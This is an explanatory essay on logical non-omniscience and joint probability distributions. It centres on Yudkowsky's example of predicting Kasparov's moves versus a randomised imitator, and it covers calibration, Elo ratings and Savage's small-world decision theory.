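# Logical non-omniscience and joint distributions over games and plans

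## What are logical omniscience and a joint distribution?

A weak chess player playing a world champion can give sensible odds on the champion's next move and be nearly certain that the champion will win. But he holds no probabilities for whole games, meaning complete sequences of moves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described himself in this position in 2008, playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He could guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that Kasparov would not let him checkmate in one move. He could predict most other moves only weakly, but he had little doubt that Kasparov would win. He explained that he is not logically omniscient and keeps no explicit joint distribution over whole games in his head. A logically omniscient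 reasoner is certain of every logical truth, and of every logical consequence of whatever it is certain of. A joint distribution over games assigns a probability to each complete game.

Both parts of the explanation are surely true of everyone. It is harder to tell whether they explain the combination of beliefs, partly because a person can lack an "explicit" joint distribution in several different ways.

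### A game small enough to write out

In a two-move game, White plays A or B, then Black replies X or Y. White wins if the moves are A then X, or B then Y; otherwise Black wins.

An onlooker thinks White will play A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. These are marginal probabilities, which describe one variable without regard to the rest of the game. If White plays A, the onlooker expects X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2. If White plays B, the onlooker expects X with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.9. These are conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one event is given another.

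A trajectory is one complete sequence of moves, and this game has four trajectories. By the chain rule, the probability of a trajectory is the product of each move's probability given the moves before it.

| Trajectory | Chain rule | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 | White |
| A, then Y | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 | Black |
| B, then X | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 | Black |
| B, then Y | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 | White |

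The four numbers in the probability column, which add up to 1, are the joint distribution. Every other probability about the course of the game can be calculated from them by adding and dividing. The marginal probability that Black replies X is 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59. Someone who hears only that Black replied X can work out that the probability White played A is 0.56 / 0.59, or about 0.95. The probability that White wins is 0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83. Once the onlooker has settled his probabilities for the moves, they determine his probability for the result.

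The marginals, meaning the probabilities of each move taken singly, don't determine White's chance of winning. Suppose the onlooker still gives A 0.7 and X 0.59, but thinks Black ignores White's move. Then A, X gets 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.413 and B, Y gets 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.123, so White's chance of winning drops to their sum, about 0.54.

### Coherence, and what it makes a reasoner certain of

Probabilities are coherent when they obey the probability axioms and are consistent with all the logical relations among the propositions they cover. For a finite list of possibilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms: no probability is negative, the probabilities of the possibilities sum to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. An onlooker who kept the probabilities in the table above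 but put White's chance of winning at 0.4 would break the third axiom, and a bookmaker could sell him a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together are certain to lose him money.

Most of the difficulty here comes from the additive axiom, which makes probabilities follow logical relations. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so its probability is the sum of all their probabilities, which is 1. A contradiction holds in none, so its probability is 0. If one proposition implies another, the second holds wherever the first does, so it cannot be less probable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits Haim Gaifman with the first formal statement of coherence in this sense, in 1964.

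In the two-move game this is harmless. Black can always force a win by answering A with Y and B with X. This follows from the rules, so a coherent onlooker gives it probability 1. He can still give White an 83% chance of winning, because he expects Black to play badly. A coherent reasoner who knows the rules can be uncertain about who will win, but not about who would win under perfect play.

Chess has a value under perfect play too. Either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Textbooks usually credit this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that the result is only a minor part of that paper. Zermelo cared more about how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win. The clear statement they quote is from the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár, who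 wrote at the end of the 1920s that every position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a position in which both can avoid loss. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, proved the corresponding three-way result for all two-player games with alternating moves, complete information and a finite number of stages.

So exactly one of three statements about the opening position follows from the rules of chess, but nobody knows which one. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the rules must give that statement probability 1 and the other two probability 0.

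Kurt Konolige, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, illustrated this in *Belief and Incompleteness* with a story about two chess programs that are about to play each other. One asks the other whether it knows the rules, and it does. The first replies that it must then also know whether White has a forced win. The second agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play. But neither program could search the game tree to find the answer, and neither could the fastest computer that Konolige could foresee. Each program has a false model of belief, in which an agent knows all the consequences of what it believes. The rules do determine whether White has a forced win, but it doesn't follow that anyone who knows the rules knows the answer.

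In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, Konolige (1984) proposed a more realistic model, in which an agent starts with a set of beliefs in some internal language and derives some of their consequences, but not necessarily all. Such agents are called bounded agents because they have limited time and memory for computation. For chess the limit is practical, since a large enough computer could in principle finish the search. The limit is more serious for arithmetic because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. Any beliefs about logic that a computer could represent must therefore leave something out.

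### A coin and a digit of pi

Not knowing the value of chess differs from ordinary uncertainty in what would remove it, though it feels like ordinary uncertainty and may work the same way for betting. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrate the difference with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, thinking won't help, and you have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, you already have all the information you need and can find the answer by calculating.

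Your uncertainty about the coin is empirical, while your uncertainty about the digit is logical, meaning that it concerns what follows from facts or rules you already have. In the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a program and its language but not the program's output, and they say that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. Predicting Kasparov's next move involves both kinds of uncertainty. His habits and preparation are empirical matters, but which moves are good is a logical question, and a weak player could make more progress on it by thinking for longer.

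Coherent probabilities cannot represent logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A proposition cannot be less probable than one that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation forces the claim's probability to 0. Either way, a coherent reasoner cannot assign the claim a probability of about 10%.

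But 10% is the sensible answer for someone who has not done the calculation. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* recommends roughly that probability for the claim that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is a 7, if the reasoner has observed but not proved that pi's digits tend to be uniformly distributed.

Assigning sensible probabilities to statements of arithmetic while otherwise keeping ordinary logic leads to absurd results. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, gives an example. Suppose the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is odd with probability one half and even with probability one half. One of these two statements is false, and anything follows from a false statement of arithmetic, including "I will win $1 billion". So there is a one-half chance of a billion dollars, and a bet on the digit is worth at least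 $500 million. This happens because half of the bettor's probability rests on a world that logic rules out. He can keep it there only if he doesn't draw every conclusion that follows from the false assumption. A theory of logical uncertainty has to explain which conclusions he should draw.

### What calibration does and does not ask

A forecaster who can't be coherent can still aim for calibration, which is a more modest standard. He is calibrated when events he gives probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. Over many games, for example, the moves he gives a 10% probability should be played about one time in ten. If events he calls 30% likely happen 80% of the time, his forecasts are not much use.

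Yudkowsky pointed out that a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose Kasparov has 37 legal moves, and a forecaster who knows only the rules of chess gives each one a probability of 1/37. Kasparov will play exactly one of the 37, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated even though the forecast is nearly useless.

He lacks discrimination, the ability to put high probabilities on what happens and low ones on what doesn't. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One person claims 90% confidence in each answer and gets one wrong, while another claims 80% and gets two wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first person is better at telling truth from falsehood.

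Calibration is also sensitive to tiny changes in a forecast. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, a forecaster who gives 50% to each side is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events he marks "50%" occur. If he shifts to 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, he becomes badly calibrated, because the events he marks "49.9%" now occur 99% of the time. For this reason statisticians often score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which measures both calibration and discrimination. In bits of surprise, where lower is better, the quiz-taker at 90% averages 0.47 per question, the one at 80% averages 0.72, and pure guessing averages 1. The uniform forecast over 37 chess moves scores 5.2 bits every time.

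A forecaster can score well on single moves while forming his beliefs about who will win the whole game by a separate method. No test of the move forecasts will show whether they agree with those beliefs.

### Explicit, implied and absent joint distributions

The table for the two-move game is an explicit joint distribution because it lists every trajectory with its probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) similarly models belief about logic as a finite list of sentences and their probabilities. Any sentence not on the list has probability 0, so finding a sentence's probability only requires searching the list.

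A joint distribution is far more often implied than listed. "This coin is fair and the tosses are independent" fixes a probability for every possible sequence of a hundred tosses, although nobody has listed all 2<sup>100</sup> of them, a 31-digit number. Policies can also imply a joint distribution. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities for moves, in every position. If both players have one, the chain rule gives a probability for any game.

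Few people have ever considered whether 97 is prime, though most could work it out in a few seconds, and one could reasonably say either that they already believed it or that they didn't. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) built a logic of belief in which an agent believes what a finite computation derives from what it has explicitly learned. Likewise, the distribution implied by two policies is available only as far as someone computes it. Finding the probability of one named game takes a short multiplication, but finding the probability that White wins takes a sum over every game that White wins. That sum follows logically from the two policies, just as the 87,653rd digit of pi follows from pi's definition, but a person can hold the policies and still be wrong about the sum.

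There may also be no joint distribution at all, because the beliefs have gaps or because they conflict. If someone has odds on the next move but no view about later ones, a great many distributions fit their beliefs. The onlooker who keeps the table's odds on the moves but puts White's chance of winning at 0.4 has conflicting beliefs, because no assignment of probabilities to the four trajectories matches both.

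Yudkowsky's phrase rules out only the explicit table. He also supposed that he could in principle give odds on Kasparov's move in any legal position, and his imagined player RYK draws its moves at random from those odds. Together with similar odds for his own moves, these imply a distribution over whole games, even if he never computes any of it. If his confidence that Kasparov will win differs from the probability those odds imply, then no joint distribution fits all his beliefs, and more memory would not fix the inconsistency.

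## How can identical move predictions go with opposite forecasts of the result?

RYK, short for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov", picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's possible moves if someone showed him the position. In many positions those probabilities would be close to uniform, but slightly lower for moves that look wasteful or suicidal.

RYK plays much worse than Kasparov, and worse than Yudkowsky too. It has no chess knowledge beyond Yudkowsky's, and uses that poorly. Yudkowsky would play the best move he could see, whereas RYK plays that move only as often as Yudkowsky expected Kasparov to play it. RYK occasionally opens with the pawn in front of the king's knight, because Yudkowsky gave that move a small probability.

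So he expects to beat RYK easily and to lose to Kasparov, although on every turn he gives the same probabilities for RYK's move as he would for Kasparov's. If RYK makes a move he thought very unlikely, he is pleased because he assumes the random draw produced a blunder, but if Kasparov makes the same move in the same position, he assumes Kasparov has seen something he missed.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, retells the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. It compares Deep Blue with an imaginary RandomBlue, which draws its moves from your probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. Deep Blue estimates how good each move is for winning and plays the one with the highest estimate. If you expected move *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*, it rated *z* above every other move, including *x*. You may have overrated *x*,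 but that wouldn't explain why *z* beat all the rest, so *z* is probably better than you thought. When RandomBlue plays *z*, you learn nothing about how good *z* is.

The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent person and was told in a rejection letter that nobody could write it. If you could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Yudkowsky thinks predicting Kasparov exactly would take even more than Kasparov's skill, since you would also have to predict his mistakes. But you can be unsure of the moves and still be confident about the outcome. Like Yudkowsky, Arbital attributes this to a lack of logical omniscience, and adds that you lack the computing resources to work out whole sequences of expected moves from your beliefs about each position.

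### Why coherent forecasts have to agree

A coherent player could not hold both forecasts. Consider two games with the same colours, one against Kasparov and one against RYK. Assume that after every history (the moves made so far), the player gives the next move the same probabilities in both games. This holds for the opponent's moves because of how RYK works, and for the player's own moves because we assume he follows the same policy against both opponents.

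Write *q*(*m* | *h*) for the probability of move *m* after history *h*, whoever's turn it is. By the chain rule, a trajectory *t* with moves *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>n</sub> has probability

P(*t*) = *q*(*m*<sub>1</sub>) × *q*(*m*<sub>2</sub> | *m*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *q*(*m*<sub>n</sub> | *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>n−1</sub>).

Every factor is the same in both games, so P(*t*) is too. The rules of chess determine who wins *t*, so the player wins the same trajectories against either opponent. His chance of winning is the sum of P(*t*) over those trajectories, which is therefore the same in both games. If he gives himself a 1% chance against Kasparov, he must give himself a 1% chance against RYK.

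This only requires the player to recognise a finished game as won or lost, which beginners can do, and to have probabilities that add up correctly over all the games. It takes less than full logical omniscience, because he doesn't have to know whether White can force a win in chess.

A game against a hidden opponent also shows the conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he plays Kasparov or RYK, and nobody tells him which. He thinks Kasparov would beat him 99% of the time and RYK would beat him 5% of the time. His move predictions are the same for both, so he can't learn from the moves which one he is playing, and his probability that it is Kasparov stays at 50% through checkmate. But if the opponent wins, his beliefs about results favour Kasparov by 99 to 5, which would put that probability at about 95%. The moves determine the result, so he has reached two different probabilities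 from the same evidence.

The proof assumes that a player follows the same policy against both opponents, which he wouldn't do in practice. He would take an undefended queen from RYK, but against Kasparov he would look for a trap and might leave the queen alone. That changes the probabilities of whole games. But it can't be the main explanation for the opposite forecasts, because he would still expect to lose to Kasparov and beat RYK if he promised to play the same way against both.

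The assumption that predictions take account of the whole history matters more, because Yudkowsky imagines being shown a position without being told how it arose. Suppose an opponent has to find two good moves in a row to win, and you think he is equally likely to be a master who always finds them or a beginner who never does. Shown either position on its own, you give the good move a 50% chance. A randomiser built from those two answers has a 25% chance of finding both moves, but you give the real opponent a 50% chance. Both forecasts are coherent. The move predictions match only if you ignore what has already happened, because once you have seen the real opponent find the first move, you are certain he will find the second, whereas the randomiser still has only a 50% chance.

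This loophole probably explains little in Kasparov's case, since nobody has much doubt about how strong he is. Yudkowsky could also close it by looking at the whole game so far before giving his odds, with RYK drawing its moves from those odds. He would presumably still expect to beat RYK.

### A choice between left and right

In a smaller example, an opponent can go left or right. Going left wins for him half the time. Going right is probably a mistake. With probability 0.9 it is bad and wins only 10% of the time, but with probability 0.1 it is brilliant and wins 90% of the time. You don't know which, but an expert opponent does and goes right only when it is brilliant, so you predict that he will go right with probability 0.1. RYK goes right 10% of the time whether it is brilliant or bad.

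You think a move to the right that nobody has checked wins with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so in the opponent's place you would go left.

| Who is choosing | Chance of winning before the move | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| You, always going left | 0.50 | 0.50 | (never happens) |
| RYK | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.468 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

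This example reproduces everything in Yudkowsky's story, since you predict the same moves for the expert and RYK but expect the expert to do better than you and RYK to do worse. If the expert goes right, his chance of winning rises from 0.54 to 0.90, while if RYK goes right, its chance falls from 0.468 to 0.18. Before the move, the expert's chance is 0.072 higher than RYK's because he gains 0.04 over you by knowing more, and RYK loses 0.032 by choosing at random when it could always go left.

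But in this example you do have a joint distribution over the move and the unknown quality of going right, and it is small enough to write out.

| Going right is | Move | Probability with the expert | Probability with RYK |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | right | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| brilliant | left | 0 | 0.09 |
| bad | right | 0 | 0.09 |
| bad | left | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In both columns, the probabilities of going right add up to 0.10. The columns differ because the expert goes right exactly when that is brilliant, while RYK's move is independent of whether going right is brilliant.

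This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof requires the result to follow from the moves, and here the same move to the right wins 90% of the time for one opponent and 18% of the time for the other. Suppose how good it is to go right depends on a face-down card that the expert has peeked at. Then even a logically omniscient observer could hold all these beliefs, because he couldn't work out what is on the card by reasoning. So the combination can arise without a failure of logical omniscience whenever the opponent knows something relevant that the predictor doesn't.

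Both chess players can see the whole board, and whether a queen sacrifice forces a win follows from the rules. If it does, "the sacrifice fails against best play" is as impossible as a false statement about a digit of pi. A coherent player would give no probability to whichever possibility the rules exclude, so he would know whether the sacrifice forces a win. If it did, he would expect Kasparov to play it, and RYK, which draws its moves from his probabilities for Kasparov's moves, would usually play it too.

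If a chess player really had a probability for every combination of a trajectory and a result, against each opponent, he must have put some probability on an impossible combination, such as a game in which he checkmates Kasparov and loses. He gives each trajectory the same probability in both games, but he gives losing a higher probability against Kasparov than against RYK. So for at least one trajectory, he must think that "these moves are played and I lose" is more likely against Kasparov. But a trajectory has only one result, so either all of its probability should go to losing or none should, whoever the opponent is.

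Nobody would believe that about a game he could see in front of him. A real player avoids it because he has odds on the next move and an opinion about who has the better position, much as in the left/right example, but no definite beliefs about the thirty moves in between.

So a chess player in Yudkowsky's position, if he follows the same policy and takes account of the history, must either lack a joint distribution over games and results or have one that gives probability to combinations the rules exclude. Yudkowsky mentions both logical omniscience and the missing joint distribution in his explanation. He is right that identical move predictions can go with opposite forecasts only if the player is not logically omniscient about chess, but the joint distribution need not be missing. A player could have an explicit joint distribution over moves and the values of positions, like the table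 above, and still expect Kasparov to win and RYK to lose. He could also have no explicit distribution over games but get his sums right by some shortcut, and he would then have to give both opponents the same chance.

### Why trust the forecast of the result?

If a player's move probabilities disagree with his forecast of the result, the forecast is usually more trustworthy, because he has separate evidence for it.

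Much of that evidence is the opponent's record. Chess organisations summarise a player's past results in a rating, using a system devised by Arpad Elo. If player A has a rating *D* points above player B's, the formula for A's expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The International Chess Federation's official table (FIDE, 2023) gives 0.92 for leads of 392 to 411 points and rounds up to 1.00 for leads above 735. A world champion's lead over someone who plays a couple of casual games a year would be well above 735 points.

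Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the Elo formula on about 2.1 million games played since 1990 by players rated at least 2,000. The formula was largely accurate. Its main fault was ignoring the advantage of having White, worth about 35 points, and it also slightly overrated the stronger player. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found the same overrating in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, where the favourites scored 88.2%.

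The blog post *do you want to know a secret* (2018) explains that some overrating is expected because nobody knows the true ratings exactly. Suppose a measured gap of 400 points is really 300 or 500, with equal probability. The formula gives 0.849 for a gap of 300 and 0.947 for a gap of 500. Their average, 0.898, is lower than the 0.909 for a gap of exactly 400. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so a favourite gains less from an extra 100 points than he loses from a missing 100.

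People can also correct such forecasts by looking at more results. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) recalls that he analysed 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 and found that results differed from FIDE's table. FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 to make results match the table again.

An expected score of 0.91 counts each draw as half a win, so the favourite's chance of winning is lower than 91%. Under Berg's model of draws, players 400 points apart draw about 14% of their games when White is rated 2,400. Leaving aside White's advantage, the favourite then wins about 84% of games and loses about 2%.

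The formula uses no information about moves, only two ratings calculated from results. Strong players win because they make good moves, and a character in Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* explains how moves relate to ratings. A club player named Humman gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master rated at least 2,400. A woman named Tessa tells him that he would need a rating of about 2,330 to have that chance. When he protests that one number can't describe a chess player, she agrees that a fuller description would be a function from every position to the probabilities of his moves there. Ratings work because the stronger player's likely moves are better in most positions. A weak player can know someone's rating without knowing this function, and can bet on the result using the rating alone.

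In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he can only guess the best move for each and makes identical predictions for both. He still expects Kasparov to win because he knows Kasparov's goal and thinks Kasparov is better at reaching it.

The proof applies here as well. If the onlooker gives both players' moves the same odds after every history, swapping colours doesn't change his probabilities for the games. He therefore expects White to make the same score whether Kasparov or Mr. G plays White. Over two games, with colours swapped for the second, a coherent onlooker would have to expect them to finish level.

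In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. For this he needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route, and knows the city, but not where they are starting from. He contrasts this with a coin that someone turns over once a minute. You can work out which side will be up after a hundred minutes without imagining every step, and you can use the same rule to predict the side after any smaller number of minutes, whereas his beliefs about his friend let him predict where the car will end up but almost nothing about what it will do at the next junction.

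Suppose the route has ten junctions, and at each one the passenger gives left, right and straight on a probability of one third each. A driver who chose at random with those odds would have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, equally likely routes. If 50 of them reached the airport in time, he would get there in time less than once in a thousand trips, whereas the friend does so nearly every time.

One reader of Yudkowsky's argument saw nothing strange in this, and gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is easier to predict because the heating comes on whenever the room falls below 20°C.

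The reader is right about thermostats and the drive. In both cases the observer lacks ordinary empirical information, such as a weather report or a map, just as with the face-down card. A logically omniscient passenger could be just as unsure of the turns and just as sure of reaching the airport. The weak chess player knows the whole position but not its consequences, so Yudkowsky needs logical non-omniscience to explain the chess case but not the drive.

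A weak player who knows that Kasparov wants to win, and usually does, can infer that the game will probably be one that Kasparov wins. There are an enormous number of such games, and they begin in many different ways. To work out odds on the next move from this, the weak player would have to judge which of the 37 legal moves make a win for Kasparov more likely, and he is bad at judging that.

### Finding the mismatch, and repairing it

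He can discover the conflict without listing all possible games. He plays simulated games, called rollouts, in which he draws Kasparov's moves from his own odds for them and chooses his own moves as usual. Then he counts how many he wins. If his odds implied that Kasparov wins 99% of the time, he would have only about a 0.4% chance of winning two or more rollouts out of ten, so two wins would be strong evidence that his beliefs are inconsistent. A hundred rollouts would estimate RYK's chance of winning with a standard error of at most five percentage points, however many games of chess are possible.

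At forty moves a side, ten rollouts require 400 sets of odds on Kasparov's moves, which would be tedious but possible. Yudkowsky doesn't really need to run them, since he already expects to beat RYK. He knows that his odds on the moves wouldn't produce Kasparov's results.

He can know there is a mismatch without knowing how to fix it. He could lower his forecast of Kasparov's chances until it matched the rollouts, but then he would be ignoring Kasparov's record and making a bad bet. So he should change the odds on the moves instead, but he still has to work out which ones.

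The left/right example shows why this is difficult. Suppose you change the probability of going right from 0.1 to *p*. If RYK draws from the new odds, its chance of winning is

0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.18 × *p* = 0.5 − 0.32*p*.

This is at most 0.50, when *p* is 0, which is below the expert's 0.54. To reach 0.54, you would have to go right when it is brilliant and left when it isn't, which requires knowing what the expert knows. Setting *p* to 0 makes RYK stronger but makes your prediction worse, because the expert goes right 10% of the time. So while you lack the expert's knowledge, the odds that best predict his moves differ from the odds that would make the best player.

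To keep his forecast of the result and still be coherent, the chess player would have to assign probabilities to Kasparov's moves such that a computer choosing moves at random according to them would beat him 99% of the time. If he could do that, those probabilities would define a very strong chess player, at least against someone like him.

The weak player could force the right forecast by taking the joint distribution over games that his odds imply, scaling up the probabilities of all the games Kasparov wins until they total 99%, and scaling down the rest. The new distribution would be coherent. But Kasparov wins many of those games because the weak player leaves his queen where Kasparov can take it. Scaling them up would make the weak player expect more blunders from himself, which he has no good reason to do, as well as better moves from Kasparov.

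He can learn some chess from rollouts. If he runs a hundred after each of two candidate moves and Black does much better after one of them, he has some reason to think that Kasparov would prefer that move. But both sides play weakly in these games. Suppose a queen sacrifice works only if Black follows it with six exact moves, and RYK finds each one 30% of the time, so that it plays all six about once in 1,400 attempts. In nearly all the rollouts the sacrifice just loses a queen, so he would take them as support for his existing view that Kasparov is unlikely to play it.

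Arbital says that the player lacks the computing resources to work out the sequence of moves he expects. He can't compute the whole sum, but he could estimate it roughly with ten rollouts. Even the exact total wouldn't correct his odds for Kasparov's moves. To correct them, he would need to search for good moves, and a player who could do enough of that would be strong.

### Objections to RYK

When Yudkowsky published the argument, one of several objections from readers was that RYK shouldn't make dreadful moves at all. The reader who raised it reasoned that a well-calibrated predictor gives no probability to a move Kasparov would never play, so RYK could play such a move only if the predictor had overestimated the chance of Kasparov playing it.

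Yudkowsky invited this objection by saying that RYK will "sometimes" make moves the real Kasparov would "never" make. But the objection fails even if Yudkowsky's odds are perfectly calibrated, because calibration measures how often moves are played, not whether they are played on the right occasions. Kasparov and RYK each play one in a hundred of the moves Yudkowsky labels 1%, but Kasparov plays them when they work, while RYK plays them at random. In the left/right example, the expert goes right 10% of the time, exactly as you predicted. RYK also goes right 10% of the time, but it wins less often because it chooses those times at random.

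Small errors also add up over a game. If RYK has a 2% chance of a serious blunder on each move, about 55% of its forty-move games will contain at least one. (Researchers can measure the actual strength of programs that imitate human players' moves.)

Another reader thought the trouble was that RYK plays one move at a time. A good player finds several plans in a position, and RYK might start one plan and then make a move that belongs to another. Someone replied that most chess engines of the time also kept no plan from one move to the next and could still compete with the best players.

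That reply is correct but limited, and the chain rule shows when the objection applies. Drawing one move at a time does no harm if each set of odds takes account of the moves already made. Once RYK has started a plan, odds for a player who follows plans will favour the plan's next step, and RYK's games will have exactly the probabilities that the predictor gives to Kasparov's. If the odds are based on positions without their history, RYK can abandon a plan partway through, like the randomiser that found two good moves in a row only 25% of the time. The RYK that Yudkowsky described does have this weakness, but he could remove it without learning any more chess.

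A third reader suggested replacing Yudkowsky with Kasparov. Kasparov would give odds on his own move in every position, and a computer would choose moves at random according to those odds. This randomised Kasparov would easily beat both Yudkowsky and RYK. But could Kasparov beat it? The reader pointed out that a Kasparov who had solved chess couldn't, because he would give probability 1 to winning moves and his randomised copy would play perfectly too.

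The real Kasparov could probably outplay a copy that picks moves at random according to his stated odds, because he does a lot of his thinking during the game. Suppose he glances at a position and says there is a 70% chance that he would play the solid move and a 30% chance that he would sacrifice, depending on what he found when he calculated. At the board he would calculate before choosing, while his copy would sacrifice 30% of the time whether or not the sacrifice worked. As in the left/right example, Kasparov after ten minutes' thought is the expert and Kasparov at first glance is the predictor. He and his copy would be equally strong only if he did all his thinking before giving the odds.

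The same point explains why imitating a stronger player should work less well than imitating yourself. You can predict your own move by choosing it, so any knowledge that goes into the move also goes into the prediction.

The last objection was that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. If being able to predict the end without the steps is a sign of intelligence, then gravity would count as intelligent.

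Another reader answered that the odds on each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will finish, but to predict that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the odds on each of his moves. If a computer picks each bounce at random, using rough probabilities of left and right, the simulated ball still falls in the hole, much like the real one. If it picks Kasparov's moves the same way, the result is RYK, which loses. A driver who acted at random would fail in the same way, and so would a heating system that switched on and off at random, regardless of the temperature.

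The more the expert knows that the predictor doesn't, the further apart the two forecasts can be. If someone tells you whether going right is brilliant, you will predict the expert's move with certainty, so RYK will make the same move and win 54% of the time, as the expert does. The gap can also narrow during a chess game. Most players would see a checkmate in one move and expect Kasparov to play it, so RYK nearly always plays it too.

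Arbital notes that the effect may disappear in a game simple and closed enough that you already know the best play. Noughts and crosses is such a game. An adult who has worked it out knows which moves are safe in every position and expects an expert to choose among them. He might not know which corner the expert will take first, but a computer that picked its moves at random from his predictions would never lose either.

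## How large is a joint distribution over whole games, and what does it cost to use?

Long before Yudkowsky, Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) used chess to show how demanding his own theory of decision was. In that theory, a person chooses among acts, and each act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away, and each choice has one result if the egg is good and another if it is rotten.

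An act also includes later choices, such as what to eat if the omelette is ruined. "Break it into the bowl" becomes several acts, one of which is to break it into the bowl and have toast if the egg is rotten. So the person chooses a single plan now instead of making a chain of decisions. Savage called this the "look before you leap" principle and contrasted it with the proverb about crossing bridges when you come to them.

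At its extreme, the principle would have everyone choose one policy for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail. Savage thought that was ridiculous. He added that following it is "utterly beyond our power" even for a picnic or a game of chess, however far we cut down the possibilities within reason. (His son Sam Savage, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes the sentence with "according to this principle", where the book has "in accordance with the principle".)

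### Small worlds

Savage kept the principle but applied it to smaller problems. People confine their attention to a "small world" with few enough states and acts that they can look before they leap within it. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

One of Savage's examples is a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible will be worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. So a definite consequence in the small world is an act with uncertain results in the full one, which Savage called the grand world.

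This can distort probabilities. Savage showed that a person's choices in a small world can satisfy all his postulates, and so imply a probability for every small-world event, without those probabilities matching the ones the person holds in the grand world. Let *g* and *h* be two small-world prizes, with *h* the better one, and let P be the grand-world probability. The probability that the small world gives to an event *B* is

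Q(*B*) = P(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*).

Here E(*h* − *g*) is how much more the person values *h* than *g* on average, and E(*h* − *g* | *B*) is the same average given that *B* happens.

Suppose Jones gives a hot summer a probability of 0.5. A convertible is worth 3 units to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, or 2 on average. If he bets on the weather with convertibles as prizes, his bets imply a probability of 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75 for a hot summer. His bets are consistent with each other, but they don't reveal what he believes about the weather.

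The two probabilities agree if the better prize has the same average advantage whichever small-world event happens. Savage thought this was a safe assumption for an ordinary lottery, because the number on the winning ticket doesn't affect how useful the money is. In general, though, he found no way to check it without knowing a good deal about the grand world. He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he called the lack of a test "ground for caution".

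A chess player who looks two moves ahead and treats "I have won a knight" as a final result is also using a small world. The knight's value depends on the rest of the game, which he has left out, and may be lowest when a strong opponent lets him take it. His odds for the next two moves can be coherent and still differ from the odds he would reach by considering the whole game.

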